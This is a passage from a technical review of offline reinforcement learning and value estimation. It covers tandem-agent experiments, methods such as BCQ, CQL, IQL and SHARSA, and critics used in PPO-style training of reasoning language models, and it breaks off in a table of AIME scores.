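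| The passive agent made more updates on the same data | It did worse |
| Both agents used a newer optimizer, Adam | Both improved, but the gap remained |
| The passive network learned to copy the active network's values for every action | The gap shrank greatly and closed in some games |
| The passive network trained only its output layer and shared the others | It matched the active agent |
| 10 to 20 percent of the passive agent's data came from its own play | The gap shrank substantially |
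| Half of its data came from its own play | The gap disappeared |

The first two rows separate two kinds of randomness. Repeated actions make the game less predictable, but only the agent's random choices add untried actions to the data. Random choices also make the active agent play worse, so part of the improvement in that comparison could come from measuring against a weaker agent. However, random choices also helped the copied agents keep their skill in the experiment where the original was already trained and frozen.

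The test in which the passive network copied every value comes closest to supplying the missing information, because the active agent had learned its values for rarely taken actions partly by trying them. The gap between the two agents remained in some games, possibly because the passive agent reached states that were absent from the data, though the researchers did not test this.

The effect of sharing layers is harder to interpret, because sharing left the passive network less room to extrapolate badly but also gave it features that the active agent had learned by playing. The paper's main text reports that wider networks reduced the gap in small control tasks and deeper ones increased it, but an appendix reports the opposite for both, so these experiments do not show whether a larger network would help.

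### Good results from larger datasets

Before the tandem study, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) had obtained much better results on Atari in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN agents on 60 games, stored all 50 million transitions each agent experienced, and then trained new agents on this data. The tandem agents' usual buffer contained only the most recent million transitions.

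In the table, 0 percent is the score of random play and 100 percent is the score of the fully trained DQN agent that had played online. QR-DQN estimates the distribution of returns, not only their average. REM trains random mixtures of many value estimates to satisfy the Bellman equation.

| Offline method | Median score | Games where it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with its original optimizer | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
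| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

These results show that offline agents can learn to play well without any rule that keeps them close to the recorded actions. They are weaker evidence on whether learning offline is as good as learning online with the same method. Online DQN used the original optimizer, and offline DQN with that optimizer did worse in most games. In the tandem tests, switching to Adam also helped the online agent. C51, an older relative of QR-DQN, scored 119 percent when it learned online. Agarwal and colleagues describe online QR-DQN as better than C51, so offline QR-DQN probably did worse than online QR-DQN.

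The scores also benefited from some access to the games. The researchers tested each agent in the game throughout training and reported its best score, because offline agents got worse if they trained for too long. A developer with only a fixed dataset could not use this method to choose when to stop training.

The amount of data made a large difference. On five games, QR-DQN and REM roughly matched online DQN in most cases when trained on a random 10 percent of the records (5 million transitions). With 1 percent (500,000 transitions), their performance dropped sharply and training sometimes diverged. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute their worse results to having much less data. The comparison is not exact, because even Agarwal and colleagues' smallest samples came from an agent's whole training run, and so from policies of every skill level.

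Agarwal and colleagues also ran a version of the final-buffer test on simulated robots. DDPG again did poorly offline. TD3, a later algorithm that computes its targets from the lower of two value estimates, did significantly better than both offline DDPG and the average episode in the data. That average is fairly easy to beat, since the data included the first agent's early training. Still, DDPG's failure in 2019 came partly from the algorithm, not only from the dataset.

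### Bootstrapping as cause or amplifier

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping plays "an amplifying, rather than causal role". In their account, the main cause is that a flexible network generalizes wrongly from narrow data. Small errors in its values change how the agent behaves, which takes it to states where the errors are larger. This differs from the deadly triad, in which values diverge only with bootstrapping.

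Earlier explanations gave more weight to the loop between estimates and targets. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) proposed one and tested it by replacing the highest-valued next action in the target with the next action recorded in the data. Training then never used value estimates for actions missing from the data, and the agent chose the action with the highest estimated value only when it played.

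On nine Atari games, this change greatly reduced overestimation at every dataset size. It scored about the same as double Q-learning with the full dataset, but considerably better with small samples. The loop therefore hurts performance when data are scarce. Double Q-learning, which corrects for noise in the maximum, still overestimated severely offline.

Gulcehre and colleagues also tried learning from observed returns, without bootstrapping, and the agent played poorly. This fits Ostrovski and colleagues' account but doesn't prove it, since noise in the returns could also have hurt learning. The copied agents are better evidence, because they kept getting new games from the frozen original and their error on the returns was low.

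Separating two failures resolves much of the disagreement. The first is that values grow without limit, as they seemed to do in the Hopper experiments. This requires bootstrapping, because observed returns are fixed targets. The second is that the network ranks a bad action above a good one. Regression on returns can cause this error without bootstrapping, and the tandem experiments show that this error is enough to ruin an agent's play on Atari.

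How much each contributes probably depends on the task. TD3's better results suggest that DDPG's way of computing targets mattered a great deal on the robots, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways. Ostrovski and colleagues did not repeat their no-bootstrapping tests on those robots, so their conclusion is well supported for Atari but less certain for continuous control.

They also conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. Agarwal and colleagues' agents are a partial counterexample, since they learned to play well from fixed data. However, the agents' later decline is what the conjecture would predict if training continued indefinitely.

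### A 2025 test with a world model

These experiments all trained the agent directly on recorded transitions. An agent with a world model can also simulate actions that the data lack, which might help it avoid the problem. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) using DreamerV3, which trains its policy entirely on imagined transitions. They used 31 tasks, mostly involving simulated robots, and repeated each experiment three times.

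The tandem effect appeared again in many of the tasks. Offline agents also did worse than the active agent when they could sample freely from its complete records, though the gap was usually smaller. In a maze, the final active agent's path went through places that appeared a median of 650 times in its training data, compared with 37 for the tandem agent. The tandem agent had wandered into parts of the maze where its world model was inaccurate, and it failed to reach the goal.

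A policy that trains on imagined transitions can learn to exploit mistakes in the world model. When the active agent acts on those mistakes, the results correct the model. To test whether the model was the only problem, Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. The gap between the agents nearly disappeared in a hopping task but remained large for a four-legged robot. The experiment shows that a policy can fail even with a model that another agent used successfully, though it does not isolate the effect of bootstrapping.

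Training on expert data again hurt performance. Agents trained only on the second half of the active agent's records, when it was most skilled, did worse than those trained on all of them. Gulcehre and colleagues had found a related pattern in a simulated 3D environment, where replacing a quarter of an expert's actions with random ones improved the results of several offline methods.

As in the Atari study, a small amount of the agent's own experience helped a lot. When 10 percent of the data came from the offline agent's own actions, it matched the active agent's performance. In a few tasks, such as a simplified version of Space Invaders, it did well even without data from its own actions.

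Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect new data only when its world model's error on new test runs was more than 1.35 times its error on the recorded data. The agent performed similarly with an average of 5.67 percent of its own data. But the check requires four test runs in the environment every 5,000 steps, so it cannot help an agent that can learn only from recorded data.

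## Trials of methods that limit extrapolation error

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot correct its value estimates by trying actions, so researchers have changed how it learns. Batch-constrained Q-learning (2019) considers only actions that resemble those in the data. Conservative Q-learning (2020) lowers the estimates for actions the data don't support. Implicit Q-learning (2021) trains the network without evaluating unrecorded actions. Each method makes the values satisfy a different version of the Bellman equation.

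### The decision problem that a dataset defines

Tabular Q-learning still converges when it samples from a fixed dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues proved in 2019 that it converges to the optimal values of a different decision problem, which the dataset defines:

- If the data contain an action in a state, its outcomes have the same frequencies as in the data.
- If the data lack the action, it ends the episode and pays whatever value the table held for it before training.

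In the earlier two-state example, the best policy alternates between the states, and the data contain no examples of going forward in state 2. Suppose the table starts with a value of 20 for that action. Q-learning then settles at 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 for going forward from state 1, although the true value is 5.26. An estimate of 19 would be the correct optimal value if going forward in state 2 paid 20 and ended the episode.

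For a given policy, the gap between its true value and its value in the dataset's problem follows an equation much like Bellman's:

gap now = Σ [ p(s′|s, a) − p_data(s′|s, a) ] [ r + γ V_data(s′) ] + γ × expected gap one step later

The first term is the effect of wrong transition probabilities at the current step. The gap is zero for every possible reward function if and only if the probabilities are right at every state and action the policy reaches. One record of each transition is enough in a deterministic environment, but getting the probabilities exactly right in a random one may take infinitely many.

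### Batch-constrained Q-learning

This result suggests restricting the agent to policies that stay within the data. In a table, batch-constrained Q-learning uses the target

r + γ max over recorded a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and applies the same restriction when the agent acts. In the example, going back is the only recorded action in state 2, so the estimates stay at their correct values and the agent keeps alternating. The older method described earlier restricted only the targets.

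The optimality equation still holds, but its maximum is taken only over recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment the method finds the best policy that uses only recorded transitions, provided the data consist of complete runs. From any state in the data, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. However, the method cannot find a better policy that requires unrecorded actions, so it will not recommend the best dose of a drug if no doctor ever gave that dose.

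In a continuous task, the same state rarely occurs twice, so the deep version, BCQ, trains a generative network to produce actions that resemble those recorded in similar states. To act, it draws n candidates from this network, uses another network to shift each one by at most Φ, and takes the candidate with the highest Q-value. This is imitation when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow.

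BCQ also trains two Q-networks and computes its targets from a weighted mix of their estimates:

λ × lower estimate + (1 − λ) × higher estimate

If the estimates are 6 and 10 and λ is 0.75, the mix is 7, below their average of 8. The networks' estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the mix steers the agent away from actions that lead to unfamiliar states.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of dataset on which DDPG had failed, and on a fourth with 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and noisily otherwise. With the same settings throughout, BCQ was the only method to match or beat the data-collecting policy in every test. Plain imitation did better than BCQ only on clean expert data. BCQ's value estimates also stayed stable on Hopper, while those of DDPG and DQN were unstable.

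The method relies on a good model of how the data's actions were chosen. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model is hard to learn when the data come from several sources. They tested BEAR and BRAC, two later methods that also keep the policy close to the data, on mixtures of random and expert behaviour for a simulated two-legged walker. The mixtures came from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets. Neither method scored above 3 on D4RL's scale, where random play scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

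### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' own method, CQL, leaves the policy unconstrained and changes the values instead. For each recorded transition, its loss is

α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ] + ½ (Bellman target − Q(s, recorded action))²

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the expression in brackets lowers the highest estimates and raises the recorded action's estimate. These effects largely cancel when the recorded action has the highest estimate. If an unrecorded action has a high estimate, the expression only lowers it, until it is well below the others.

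A simpler version, which evaluates a fixed policy π with a table, shows what happens to the Bellman equation. Let b(a|s) be the share of the data in state s that contains action a. Minimizing the loss gives

new Q(s, a) = Bellman target − α [ π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 ]

Suppose the data contain one action 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, while the policy takes each half the time. With α = 1, the common action's value rises by 0.44 and the rare one's falls by 4, so the average value over the policy's choices falls by 1.78. If the policy chose actions in the same proportions as the data, neither value would change.

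The values CQL learns satisfy the Bellman equation for an altered reward, which is lower for actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the data. By design, these values therefore have a Bellman error under the real reward. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's policy maximizes the return in the decision problem defined by the data, minus a penalty for departing from the data's action frequencies.

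If α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, a lower bound on its true value. With more data, a smaller α is enough. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so estimates for individual actions can still be too high. The proofs cover tables, linear features and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

Kumar and colleagues checked the bound on three Hopper datasets by subtracting the policy's true value from its estimated value:

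| Method | Medium and expert data | Data from a whole training run | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the upward push on recorded actions | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | 66 | 1,399 | 4 |
| Lowest estimate of 20 networks | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
| Lowest estimate of 2 networks | 3.7 million | 15 million | 26 trillion |

CQL's estimates were too low in all three cases, as intended. Taking the lowest of several networks' estimates, a standard way to limit overestimation, failed badly even with 20 networks.

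On the mixtures of random and expert data, CQL scored 91 for Walker2d, 93 for HalfCheetah and 111 for Hopper, while the best scores from other methods were 3, 53 and 11. On data from a single policy, its advantage was small. It also did well on Atari with 1 percent of the records that Agarwal and colleagues had collected. On Q*bert it scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the better of QR-DQN and REM. With 10 percent of the records, QR-DQN or REM beat it on two of the five games, so its conservative value estimates helped most when data were scarce.

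Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Tutorial, Review, and Perspectives on Open Problems*, warn that the basic form of the penalty tends to underestimate values too much. In tests from *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL did worse as the share of random data in a mixture rose. One possible reason is that the formula penalizes an action more when it is rarer in the data. If half the data in a state contain the expert's action, the penalty for a policy that always takes it is α. If only a tenth do, the penalty is 9α, although the action is just as good.

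### Implicit Q-learning

BCQ and CQL both still ask the network about actions that are not in the data, either through generated candidates or through the penalty. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this entirely while learning values. Their method, IQL, trains V and Q separately:

loss for V = average of w (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

loss for Q = average of ( r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

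Both averages use recorded actions only. The weight w is τ when Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions, as in Sarsa. A higher τ gives the better actions more weight. If a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 10, V is 5 when τ = 0.5, 9 when τ = 0.9 and 9.9 when τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the optimal value among recorded actions, which is also the goal of batch-constrained Q-learning.

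IQL learns separate Q and V functions so that lucky outcomes don't inflate its estimates of an action's value. If an action leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, its value is 5, but applying the uneven weights directly to the observed targets would give 9. The loss for Q therefore weights all outcomes equally, which averages over luck, and the loss for V then favours the better actions.

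Setting the derivative of V's loss to zero shows that V is the value of a policy that takes recorded actions but favours, by a factor of τ/(1 − τ), those whose value exceeds V. The values satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation for that policy. The policy lies between the one that collected the data and the best one the data support.

Good actions that are rare therefore have little effect on V. If the action worth 10 makes up only 1 percent of the data in that state, V is 0.8 when τ is 0.9 and 5 when τ is 0.99. Raising τ further makes training harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for running robots.

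IQL also needs a separate step to obtain a policy. This step trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)]). With β = 3, an action whose Q-value is 1 above V(s) gets about 20 times the weight of one whose Q-value equals V(s). Training does not force this policy to match the one whose values IQL learned.

### Where bootstrapping pays off

Kostrikov and colleagues compared these methods on two groups of D4RL datasets. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated robot has to run or hop, and many of the recorded attempts are already good. In the ant mazes, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal. Few or no recorded attempts in the larger mazes take a good route from start to goal, so the agent has to join pieces of different attempts. The scores below are totals over each group's datasets.

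| Method | Nine locomotion datasets | Six ant-maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all the data | 467 | 100 |
| Imitation of the best 10 percent | 666 | 134 |
| Values of the data-collecting policy, improved once | 685 | 125 |
| CQL | 699 | 304 |
| IQL | 692 | 378 |

On the locomotion tasks, imitating the best tenth of the data does nearly as well as any method that learns values. The maze results are better evidence that bootstrapping can produce behaviour that no single run contains. On the two datasets for the largest maze, IQL scored 40 and 48, while CQL scored 16 and 15. Imitating all the data scored 0 on both.

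IQL's results are sensitive to its settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that each of five changes, made alone, cut IQL's total score by 14 to 17 percent. The changes included raising τ too far and not rescaling rewards.

### Normalization and the edge of the action range

Layer normalization helped PQN learn without a target network, so it might also limit extrapolation in offline learning. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains why it can help but may not be enough. Outside its data, a ReLU network tends to continue in a straight line, so estimates that are rising at the edge of the recorded actions keep rising beyond it. Layer normalization bounds the estimates, but the bound can still be higher than any estimate within the data.

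The researchers trained Q-networks with Sarsa, so the training targets used only recorded actions. They then searched for the action with the highest estimate in each state and measured its size as a fraction of the largest action allowed.

| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued action, no normalization | Highest-valued action, layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
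| Robotic hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant maze, small | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ant maze, ultra | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With or without normalization, the highest-valued action was nearly always at the edge of the allowed range, as expected from straight-line extrapolation. This does not prove that those actions were bad, since full force is sometimes the right choice for a robot, but it is very unlikely that extreme actions were nearly always best in four such different datasets.

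The proposed remedy, PARS, multiplies all rewards by a large constant and keeps layer normalization. Larger targets force the network to distinguish more finely between inputs, so raising the estimate for a recorded action has less effect on distant actions. PARS also trains the network to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed range, so the estimates slope downwards at the edge. The paper reports that PARS matched or beat earlier methods on D4RL and did particularly well in the ultra maze.

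Like CQL, this remedy is meant to make estimates cautious more than accurate. In one of the paper's illustrations, the true value is proportional to the distance from the centre, and the network is trained only on points within a radius of 0.5. Scaling the rewards lowers the estimates outside that circle relative to those inside. If the true value is also proportional to distance outside the circle, it keeps rising there, so the lower estimates are safer but less accurate.

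### From values to a policy

All this work assumes that bad values are what holds offline agents back. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested the assumption in 15,488 training runs across eight environments. They varied separately how much data the values and the policy learned from, and they combined different ways of learning values with three ways of turning values into a policy:

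- weighted imitation, as in IQL
- drawing candidates from an imitation policy and taking the one with the highest value, much as BCQ does
- training the policy directly to maximize Q, with a penalty for moving away from the recorded actions

On exploratory data for a simulated walker, policies trained using IQL's values scored 99 with weighted imitation and 191 with direct maximization. Replacing IQL's values with Sarsa's changed those scores only slightly, to 94 and 193. Direct maximization did about as well as weighted imitation or better in 15 of 16 comparisons.

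Weighted imitation can only blend recorded actions, while direct maximization can move somewhat beyond them. This is why the best results came from partly relaxing IQL's rule against querying unrecorded actions. The rule protects the value estimates from extrapolation error, but it also keeps the policy from making full use of them.

The exception was a large ant maze with sparse rewards, where the agent had to connect many steps and value learning mattered most. Every method of obtaining a policy scored 0 there with Sarsa's values and 12 to 24 with IQL's.

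The study covers only methods that learn values without involving the policy, and these methods already avoid the worst overestimation. It found that once extrapolation error is under control, improving the values further is often not the most useful change, which does not imply that extrapolation error was unimportant to begin with.

### States outside the data

The methods described so far restrict actions. Kumar and colleagues point out that training Q never requires values at unrecorded states, because every next state in a target comes from the data. At run time, though, small mistakes can take the agent to states that are not in the data.

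Park and colleagues measured this by comparing the actions of IQL agents with those of an expert policy in states from the training data, held-out states from the same source, and states the agents reached when they acted. They then let the agents continue learning from their own experience in six tasks. In many of them, the agents' error relative to the expert stayed flat on both sets of recorded states but fell on the states the agents reached themselves. The error on those states was also the best predictor of the agents' scores.

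The researchers conclude that offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can on the states in the data, and that performance depends mainly on how well the policy generalizes to new states. The states an agent visits change as it learns, so the error they measure could fall partly because a better agent stays in familiar states. Even then, the problem would lie in states missing from the training data.

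If so, more varied data should help even when the recorded actions are worse. Park and colleagues added noise to expert policies before collecting data, and agents trained on the noisier data generally did better. This result agrees with the earlier experiments in which random actions helped passive agents.

They also tried correcting actions at run time. Their simplest method moves each action a small step in the direction that raises its estimated value most:

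a ← a + β × gradient of Q(s, a) with respect to a

This improved on plain IQL in many of eight tasks without any further training. In the states the agent reached, the value network evidently contained useful information that the policy had not learned. Consistent values can therefore remain useful somewhat outside the data, although these experiments do not show how far.

### Long tasks

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether missing data was the only obstacle to solving hard tasks. They used up to a billion transitions per task, a thousand times the usual amount, on four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots have to reach given goals. One task is to steer a humanoid through a giant maze, two are to solve button puzzles with a robot arm, and the last is to rearrange eight cubes.

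The researchers removed other difficulties where they could, giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and dropping goals that might require going beyond the data. They checked that the data were good enough by showing that the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data collected in the same way.

Even so, none of four standard methods, including IQL, solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100 percent as the data grew. Using a network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped somewhat on some tasks but did not solve them, and neither did changing the learning rate, batch size or training length.

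Park and colleagues attribute this partly to errors that accumulate over bootstrapped steps. They isolated the effect in a task that works like a combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and one mistake sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end, with no discounting. The data cover all states and actions evenly, so extrapolation error plays no part.

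One experiment compared DQN with one-step and 64-step targets. Both versions had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step version had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end of the episode. Small errors in the same direction would produce this pattern, because value error is the sum of later Bellman errors. If every one-step target is off by 0.1, an estimate 4,096 steps from the end is off by about 410. With 64-step targets, the same estimate depends on a sequence of only 64 targets, so an error of 0.1 in each adds up to 6.4.

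Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Longer targets helped, but as with the Atari results, part of the benefit could come from faster learning.

On many of the robot tasks, switching to longer targets improved performance and increased the benefit from more data, with no other change to the method or network. Shortening the policy's task, by having one policy propose a subgoal some steps ahead and another choose the actions to reach it, also helped, but on different problems. With the eight cubes, even imitation needed this division to score above zero.

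Park and colleagues combined the two ideas in SHARSA. The method samples several subgoals from a model trained to imitate the data, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and then follows a policy trained by imitation to reach it. It estimates the values using Sarsa with n-step targets.

SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all. Like other methods that use long targets, they assume that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can be a fundamental problem, and describes three ways in which shortening the horizon removes information needed to identify the best policy.

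### Results from 2026

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) trains values with inequalities that span n steps. One is that the optimal value is at least the expected n-step target, since by definition no recorded sequence of actions can do better on average than the best one. A learner can use this as a lower limit without assuming that the recorded actions were good.

The strongest scores on the billion-transition tasks come from a comparison in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (September 2026). One method succeeded 96 to 100 percent of the time on one goal in the giant humanoid maze and two goals in each button puzzle, so offline learning can succeed on some long-horizon tasks. But on a four-cube goal, with 100 million transitions, the same method succeeded 25 percent of the time, while another succeeded 77 percent of the time. On an eight-cube goal, no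 method exceeded 1 percent, even with a billion transitions.

With smaller datasets, long tasks remain hard even in mazes. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also from September, reports success rates of 76 and 41 percent on two goals in a giant ant maze but 0 to 20 percent on the other three. In a large humanoid maze, its method averaged under 2 percent over five goals. Most of the other methods were also close to zero, and the best result by any method on a single goal was 48 percent.

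## Measurements of value networks in language-model training

Fujimoto and colleagues measured value errors by returning a simulated robot to a recorded state and running the policy again from there. This is even easier with text, because a researcher can return to any point in an answer by giving the language model the text up to that point and letting it continue. Researchers can therefore directly check the accuracy of value networks used to train language models to reason.

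### Text as a decision process

When a language model trains on mathematics problems, each answer is an episode. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and each action adds one token. Transitions are deterministic, because the next state is always the old text with the new token at the end. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete, for instance 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rewards are normally not discounted.

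The value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Until the last token, the Bellman equation has no reward term:

V(text) = Σ π(token | text) V(text + token)

Suppose the model has a 60 percent chance of writing a token after which it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and otherwise succeeds 10 percent of the time. The value before it writes the token is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

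Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, trains a value network alongside the language model. Researchers call this network the critic. PPO uses it to compute an advantage for each token, then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The advantage is a weighted sum of temporal-difference errors δ:

advantage = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

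For every token before the last, δ is V(text + token) − V(text). With λ at 0, the advantage is how much the token changed the estimated chance of success. With λ at 1, the estimates for later states cancel, so the advantage is the final reward minus V(text).

### A critic compared with sampled values

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested PPO's critic on competition-level problems from MATH and easier ones from GSM8K, using language models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. They split each answer into reasoning steps, generated 256 continuations from each step, and took the share of correct ones as the true value. The standard error of this reference value is at most about 0.03.

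Sampling can locate the step where an answer goes wrong. In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the task is to find g(4). The model started to calculate f(4) when it should have looked for the x for which f(x) = 4. Its estimated chance of success fell by 0.6 at that step. Most steps changed the estimate little or not at all.

The table shows how the 7-billion-parameter model's critic did on MATH, compared with averaging a few sampled continuations.

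| Test | PPO's critic | Sampled continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the reference value | Low at first, rising to 65% | 70–90% |
| Picking the best of five possible next steps | Near chance for most of training | High accuracy |
| Error as the answer gets longer | Grows | Shrinks |

The first test makes both methods look more accurate than they are. The sampling method used nine continuations by default, so its estimates are multiples of one ninth, and none is within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The method could score as well as it did only if many partial answers were almost certain to succeed or fail. The critic often got even these wrong, mistaking hopeless answers for good ones and vice versa.

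The critic explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in values, a standard measure by which it looked well trained. A critic can reach such a figure by telling easy problems from hard ones, which does not help it choose between two next steps for the same problem. In the Atari experiments, a low average error similarly accompanied a bad ranking of actions.

Bootstrapping can't explain these errors. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried λ values from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best, so their critic learned from observed outcomes rather than its own estimates. They suggest that it memorized the early steps, which resemble its training data, and could not generalize to the more varied later ones. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits another of their results. When they made the model's answers more random, PPO's training became worse and eventually diverged, while training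 with sampled values improved.

VinePPO keeps PPO but replaces the critic's estimates with the average return of nine continuations from each reasoning step. It reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models on both datasets. On MATH with the larger model, each training step took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and about two thirds of the time.

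Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the improvement to better value estimates, since they changed nothing else in PPO's settings. But the comparison also changed how training used the estimates. PPO ran with λ at 1, so each token's advantage included the randomness of everything sampled after it. VinePPO subtracts the value before a step from the value after it, which corresponds to λ at 0, and gives every token in the step the same advantage. Accurate values make this change possible, but the experiment does not separate its effect from the effect of the better estimates themselves.

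### Training without a critic

A critic is usually about as large as the language model it helps to train. In the VinePPO experiments, the larger critic and its optimizer needed 112 gigabytes of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves this cost by having no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage:

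(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If one of four answers is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the wrong answers gets −0.58.

In GRPO, the group's average reward estimates only the value of the problem before any of the answer is written. GRPO does not estimate the values of partial answers, so it has nothing to bootstrap from and no Bellman equation to enforce. It also avoids having to learn a value function from a language model, a task for which research had not established best practices, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

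Without a critic, GRPO treats all the steps of an answer alike. In the g(4) example, it would discourage the model's correct first step as much as the mistake that followed. This partly averages out over many answers, because good steps occur more often in right answers, but the learning signal is noisier. But if a critic can hardly tell good steps from bad ones, dropping it loses little. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this as a reason why simpler methods do as well as PPO.

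GRPO also needs several answers to each problem, and they must differ in reward. If all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *$V_0$* (2026) describes this weakness and also the critic's, whose target keeps moving because the policy it evaluates keeps changing. *SPPO* is a compromise that keeps a value estimate but treats the whole answer as a single action, which removes the need for several answers per problem.

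Practitioners often drop the critic to save memory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, estimates that doing so frees close to half of a run's memory without making the results worse.

### Repairing the critic

PPO has more serious problems with long answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yufeng Yuan, Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a long chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the final answer. Under ordinary PPO, the model's answers soon became much shorter and its exam scores fell. They traced this to two biases in the critic.

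The first problem came from the critic's starting weights, which developers often take from a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. A reward model tends to give unfinished text a low score, so the estimated value rises as the text gets longer, whatever its quality, and every rise counts as a positive temporal-difference error. If the estimate rises by 0.001 per token and λ is 0.95, a token far from the end gets an advantage of 0.02 from this drift alone, compared with 0.008 for the tenth token from the end. Training therefore favoured early tokens over late ones, and the answers became shorter.

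The second bias came from bootstrapping. With λ at 0.95, the final reward enters the critic's training target multiplied by 0.95 for each token between the current position and the end. A hundred tokens from the end, the factor is 0.006, so the target consists almost entirely of the critic's own estimates. In Sutton's random walk, bootstrapping worked because the walks kept returning to the same five positions, and repeated updates passed information about the outcome back to earlier positions. Two long answers rarely share the same text beyond the first few words, so this information can reach earlier tokens only if the critic generalizes well from one answer to another.

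Yufeng Yuan and colleagues made two changes to the critic's training and called the resulting method VC-PPO. Before the language model starts to learn, the critic trains on the model's answers with the final reward as the target. During the main training, the critic keeps this target, which is equivalent to setting its λ to 1, while the policy's advantages still use a λ of 0.95. The critic therefore learns by Monte Carlo regression, and only the policy's advantages use bootstrapping.

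Bootstrapping helps when estimating the policy's advantages. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 41.3 percent with a policy λ of 0.95, 41.9 percent with 0.99, and 29.4 percent with 1, where there is no bootstrapping. The researchers argue that any value function can be used this way without adding bias, but this holds only for the value they subtract from the return. When the policy λ is below 1, the advantage also includes value estimates for later states, and errors in those estimates affect the policy.

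With answers limited to a context of about 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9. With twice the context, GRPO scored 38.9 and VC-PPO 48.8. The paper's headline improvement from 5.6 to 49.0 compares scores from different context lengths. On GPQA, a set of general science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher than VC-PPO, 49.4 to 48.8. Most of the training problems were mathematical, so the better critic helped mainly on the kind of task it was trained on.

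A month later, some of the same researchers at ByteDance published *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which adds a policy λ that depends on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

This gives 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weights in the advantage then add up to 5 percent of the answer's length, so they always extend ahead by about the same fraction of the answer. The table shows AIME scores for the full method, for versions that each lack one component, and for two comparison methods. DAPO is a refined method without a critic.

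| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
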